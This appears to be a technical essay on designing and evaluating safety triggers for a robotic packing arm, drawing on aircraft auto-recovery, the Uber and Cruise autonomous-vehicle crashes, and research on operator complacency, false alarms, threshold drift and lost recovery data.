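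Each of these saves is a hazard that the pilot missed and the trigger caught. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one case in which no warning could have helped because the pilot was unconscious. But the number of saves is only the numerator of the conditional catch rate. The denominator also includes crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't.

The packing arm's team can copy two features of Auto GCAS. Its trigger uses information that doesn't depend on what the pilot perceives, and it acts only when a person would be too late. The arm's trigger can do the same with joint angles and a map of fixed posts. The evidence for Auto GCAS doesn't apply to learned triggers, because Auto GCAS calculates a collision with terrain that stays where the map shows it. Cartons move, and no map shows how a transformer will twist in the gripper. Recovery is also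 simpler for an aircraft, which nearly always needs to climb, while the arm's safe response depends on what it is holding.

The surgical experiments that Bergholz and colleagues reviewed provide evidence that haptic feedback is useful during takeovers. But the surgeon still made the decision in those experiments, so they don't show how often an automatic force limit would catch a surgeon's mistake.

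Automatic emergency braking in cars suggests another way to measure the conditional catch rate. Drivers with and without the system both brake for the dangers they notice. If the two groups drive similar cars in similar conditions, the difference in their crash rates is what the automatic brake adds. As long as the system doesn't change how people drive,

conditional catch rate = 1 − (harm rate with triggers / harm rate without).

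A warehouse with 20 packing arms could apply this by switching on a new transformer trigger for ten randomly chosen arms and letting it run silently on the other ten. If each arm makes 600 lifts a day and operators miss one drop per 2,000 lifts, each group would have about 60 missed drops in 20 days without the trigger. If the ten arms with the trigger had 12, the estimated conditional catch rate would be 1 − 12/60 = 80%. This comparison uses real hazards and real operators, so it avoids the main weaknesses of a staged test. It is suitable only for hazards that damage goods, because withholding a trigger that protects people could lead to injuries.

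## New blind spots the triggers create

Comparing packing arms that have live triggers with those that have silent ones assumes that operators watch both groups equally closely, but an operator who knows a trigger is active may watch less. This is one of seven ways a combined gate can go wrong. The table ranks them by how strong the evidence is that each problem occurs. A well-documented crash can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is.

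| Rank | What goes wrong | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers switch off a safety function that conflicts with the learned system | Federal investigation of a fatal crash, with recorded data, simulations and a track test |
| 2 | A trigger fires but misclassifies the event, so the response adds harm | Engineering analysis of one crash from the vehicle's records |
| 3 | The operator watches less | Controlled experiments with mixed results |
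| 4 | People stop acting on alarms that are usually false | Research on other automation, and a design decision that preceded a fatal crash |
| 5 | Thresholds no longer fit a retrained policy | Robot tests that changed more than the policy's training |
| 6 | The danger lies in what an object is, not how it moves | Follows from what the scores measure |
| 7 | Automatic stops remove recoveries from the training data | Mostly reasoning, with indirect support from robot tests |

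### A safety function that engineers switched off

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's driving system was in control. The US accident investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), gives two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

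Uber's own emergency braking was weaker in some respects than Volvo's. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the system suppressed that braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the system still couldn't avoid the collision after the delay, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

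The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up one of those seconds.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each restriction contributed. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency.

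| Braking from that moment | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, but with Uber's limits on braking force and on how fast it could build up | About 35 mph |
| Uber's maximum braking force, applied instantly | About 18 mph |
| The car's full braking force, applied instantly | Car stops about 1.5 metres short |

Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the last two rows overstate how much braking would have helped. Even so, they show that removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

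Volvo simulated its own system with 20 variations of the woman's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed Volvo specified for the pedestrian function. However, when the British research centre Thatcham Research repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. The investigators concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

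Uber resolved the conflict after the crash by changing its radar frequency, keeping Volvo's braking active and phasing out the delay. These changes probably meant more needless hard stops, which are also risky. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although that count doesn't show how many followed a needless stop.

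A packing team could also be tempted to disable the grip limit if it keeps interrupting a new policy. A disabled trigger is hard to spot in the logs because it raises no alarms, just like a working trigger in a week without problems. The Volvo module that normally records the safety functions' activity had no data from the fatal trip. The packing arm should therefore log a live reading from every trigger, not just its alarms, and should not start if any reading is missing. When systems conflict, a stop command overrides a movement command. The drawback is that a broken sensor halts work until someone repairs it.

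### A response that adds harm

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran over her. Its collision trigger then set off a response that made her injuries worse.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't recognise this because of a map error, so the taxi drove on with the pedestrian underneath.

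Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the published records into a timeline.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the live video while the taxi is moving |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the taxi into a degraded mode, which ends the manoeuvre |
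| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The taxi stopped for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for a remote operator to assess the scene. Koopman argues that it should have needed an operator's permission to move again. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

The taxi had the information it needed to stop earlier. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The check that ended the manoeuvre monitored how well the taxi could drive, not whether someone was underneath. Without that check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

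Cruise commissioned the Exponent analysis, and Koopman relied on the same records, so the two accounts are not independent. But they agree on the main sequence of events, which reflects badly on the company. Cruise later updated the software, and the recall notice *Cruise Llc* covers 950 vehicles.

The packing arm has a similar weakness. It is programmed to stop and retreat when something touches its forearm, a response designed for collisions with cartons. If a worker's sleeve has caught on the arm, retreating will pull the worker along. Joint torque sensors often can't locate a contact, so the controller can't reliably tell these cases apart.

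A safer response is to stop, back off by 5 millimetres and continue only if the force falls. If it doesn't, the arm should wait for someone on site. A pinned hand may then stay pinned for longer, which makes the manual brake release more important. A harmful response shows up in the logs as a second alarm of a different kind within a few seconds of the first, such as a jump in motor current just after a retreat.

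### An operator who watches less

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the job requires and missing problems as a result. The operator of the Uber car was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

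The investigators call her distraction a typical effect of complacency, but one crash can't show that automation caused it. That requires comparing people with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes such an experiment, in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Those with the aid had much lower response rates than those who relied only on the instruments.

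*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares how people handled the same events with and without an aid. When the aid failed, people missed events, which the paper attributes to the aid's presence rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. But the aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it worked.

Whether a trigger helps overall therefore depends on how many hazards it covers. Let p be the share of hazards the operator misses without triggers, p′ the share the operator misses with them, q the share of covered hazards that the triggers miss, and u the share of hazards that no trigger covers. If the misses are independent, the combined gate misses

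p′ · [q · (1 − u) + u].

Suppose the operator misses 40% of hazards when working alone (p) and 60% with the triggers in place (p′), and the triggers miss 20% of the hazards they cover (q). If the triggers cover every hazard, the operator and triggers together miss 12%. If the triggers cover only half, the combined miss rate is 36%. Once more than about 58% of hazards are uncovered, it is higher than the operator's original 40%.

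Experiments have produced different results on when complacency occurs. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found it when people had other tasks, but people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, mind wandering did not depend on reliability, but the experiment had only 16 volunteers, and people whose minds wander don't necessarily miss hazards.

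The evidence on remedies is discouraging. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to flag. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed a wrong instruction, but not how often they missed an event. The NTSB, however, criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its cars, partly because a colleague reminds the driver of the job. A second person may be better at preventing phone use than at catching rare failures.

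After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in that seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 hours. The camera can show that someone is facing the road, but not that they would recognise a hazard.

For the packing arm, the best-supported measure is to give the operator no other task while watching, although the triggers then save much less labour than they could. The team should also stage occasional hazards using dummy goods, with the learned triggers silenced but the limits that protect people still on. If operators catch 60% of these hazards in the first month and 40% in the third, they are probably relying on the triggers. These tests take time away from packing.

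### Alarms that people stop acting on

False alarms are a common reason people neglect or disable automation. Designers often choose a threshold without considering how rare the hazard is, so even a trigger with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong nearly every time it fires.

In the break-even calculation, the robot drops an object once in 2,000 lifts, and the transformer trigger catches 80% of those drops. At 600 lifts a day, the trigger raises a genuine alarm about once every four days.

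| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 29% |
| 0.04% | 0.24 | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator sees about 25 false alarms for every real one and has good reason to expect the next to be false. For half the alarms to be real, the rate has to fall to 0.04%. Calibrating a threshold for that rate takes at least 2,499 good runs, or just over four days of work. A threshold that high would probably also miss more drops.

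Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when none does). *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) notes that false alarms and misses affect the two unequally. It is unclear whether this is because one kind of error is more noticeable or because the errors affect trust differently. The paper's experiment investigated this by having 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision aid prone to either misses or false alarms.

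There is little evidence from robots. In the outdoor trial by Jiang and colleagues, the less useful fixed-rule alerts did not significantly reduce people's trust in the robot. But sessions lasted only ten minutes, whereas a packing operator would have months to get used to false alarms.

Engineers can also overreact to false alarms, as Uber did when it added the one-second delay. The operator had to compensate when the system delayed its response, but got no warning of the delay.

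In the packing arm's logs, the warning signs are alarms that operators dismiss within a second or without opening the comparison picture, and triggers that someone has muted. The team should check how often the dismissed alarms were genuine before blaming the operators. A trigger that is often wrong should slow the arm without sounding an alarm. This adds a few seconds per lift but lets the operator focus on alarms that need a decision.

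### Thresholds that no longer fit the policy

A novelty score depends on the version of the policy it came from. Seligmann and colleagues, for example, measure the distance between a VLA's internal features and stored values. Retraining changes the features, so the stored values may no longer describe the running policy.

Suppose the threshold for the squared distance is 25, and a caught strap shifts one feature by 6 standard deviations, for a score of 36. If that feature responds half as strongly after retraining, the same strap shifts it by only 3 of the old standard deviations, so the score is 9 and the trigger does not fire. If retraining instead moves the feature's normal value by 6 old standard deviations, nearly every run scores around 36 and sets off an alarm.

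Operators notice constant alarms within an hour, but they can easily mistake a lack of alarms for an improvement in the policy. If a trigger is set to raise false alarms in 5% of good runs, the chance of no alarms in 100 good runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A log with no alarms over 100 runs therefore suggests that the threshold no longer fits.

Fixed limits can also become outdated. The packing arm's grip trigger protects a bulb only if the fingers close slowly. If a retrained policy closes them faster, the bulb can break even though the trigger works as intended. The controller should therefore limit closing speed as well as force, though this makes each grip slower.

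In robot tests by Jadhav and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, detectors became less accurate when the policy changed, which supports the general concern. But the first test also changed the task, and the second switched to a different kind of policy, so neither isolates the effect of an ordinary update, which could be smaller.

An operator who has learned to trust a trigger may also keep trusting it after an update makes it worse. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust in an automated aid depended on its initial reliability and did not follow later changes, even with immediate feedback on their own performance.

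Gao and colleagues point out that new policy weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not activate them on a robot. The team can therefore add a check between release and activation. They should store the policy, feature statistics and thresholds as one package, and the arm should not load parts from different versions. This means the team must recalibrate after each update.

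### Dangers of meaning

Some actions are dangerous only because of the objects or substances involved. If a household robot fills a child's cup with cleaning fluid, the grip is gentle, the movements are smooth, and the cup and bottle are both familiar. Force limits and novelty estimates have nothing unusual to detect, and a detector trained on task success may classify the full cup as a success.

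The packing arm could create a similar hazard by putting a 110-volt transformer into a box labelled 230 volts. Nothing goes wrong in the warehouse, but the transformer overheats when the customer plugs it in.

Vision-language models are the most promising way to catch such dangers because they connect pictures with general knowledge. A check could run as follows:

1. Before the robot acts, the model receives the camera picture, the instruction and the planned action.
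2. It names the objects involved and describes the likely result.
3. It compares that result with written safety rules.
4. If a rule might apply, the robot holds still and asks the operator.

Existing systems contain parts of this check. The vision-language model in *ShieldVLA* scores behaviour against written criteria, and Tabbara and colleagues' critic accepts a safety rule written as a sentence. Speed is less of a problem here than in failure detection, because a two-second judgement still leaves time to question an instruction before the robot starts.

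The harder problem is that the current picture may not show whether there is a danger. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot washing a cup, where correct movements don't show that the cup is clean, because cleanliness needs its own observable test. Similarly, a clear cleaning fluid in a cup looks like water, so a check that uses only the current picture would miss the danger. To catch it, the model would need a record of which bottle the robot had poured from.

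Such a check will also raise false alarms, for example when a bottle of cleaner is just standing next to a cup. For known risks, a simpler test is better. The packing arm can scan the transformer's label and compare it with the order, which takes about a second and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Evidence of the remaining errors will come from customer returns and accident reports, not from the arm's own scores, so the team should be able to trace each item back to the run that packed it.

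### Recoveries missing from the training data

A trigger stops some runs that would have ended in harm and others in which the policy would have corrected itself. The log doesn't show those recoveries because the trigger stopped the runs before they could happen.

Suppose the arm makes 100 poor grips on a transformer. Left alone, the policy would recover from 60 and drop the load in 40.

| | Policy would have recovered | Policy would have dropped the load |
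|---|---|---|
| All poor grips | 60 | 40 |
| Trigger stops the run | 45 | 36 |
| Run continues to its end | 15 | 4 |

The training data now contains 15 recoveries instead of 60. The policy also looks safer than it is, because it recovered in 15 of the 19 completed runs (79%), while its true recovery rate is 60%. If the team labels all 81 stopped runs as failures, 45 of the labels are wrong. A failure predictor trained on them will treat the start of a recovery as a sign of failure, so it will stop even more recoveries in the next round.

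No robot experiment described so far measures this cycle, but two results suggest that its parts occur. In the refrigerator task that Zhai and colleagues studied, the policy improved more when its training data included selected recordings of its own progress and recoveries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their detector, which transferred poorly, mistook a better policy's recoveries for failures.

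A falling share of training runs that contain a recovery is a warning sign if the number of automatic stops stays level or rises. The team should label the outcome of a stopped run "unknown", not "failed". After a stop, the operator can demonstrate a recovery instead of clearing the arm. This takes longer but gives the policy an example of what to do next.

The team can estimate how stopped runs would have ended by running an arm with dummy goods and randomly letting one alarm in ten pass without a stop. In the example, about eight of the 81 stopped runs would then continue, and the policy would recover in four or five of them. Counting each run that continues ten times gives an estimate for all 81. Letting these alarms pass would also add about four dropped dummies for every 100 poor grips, so the method is suitable only where a drop can't hurt anyone.
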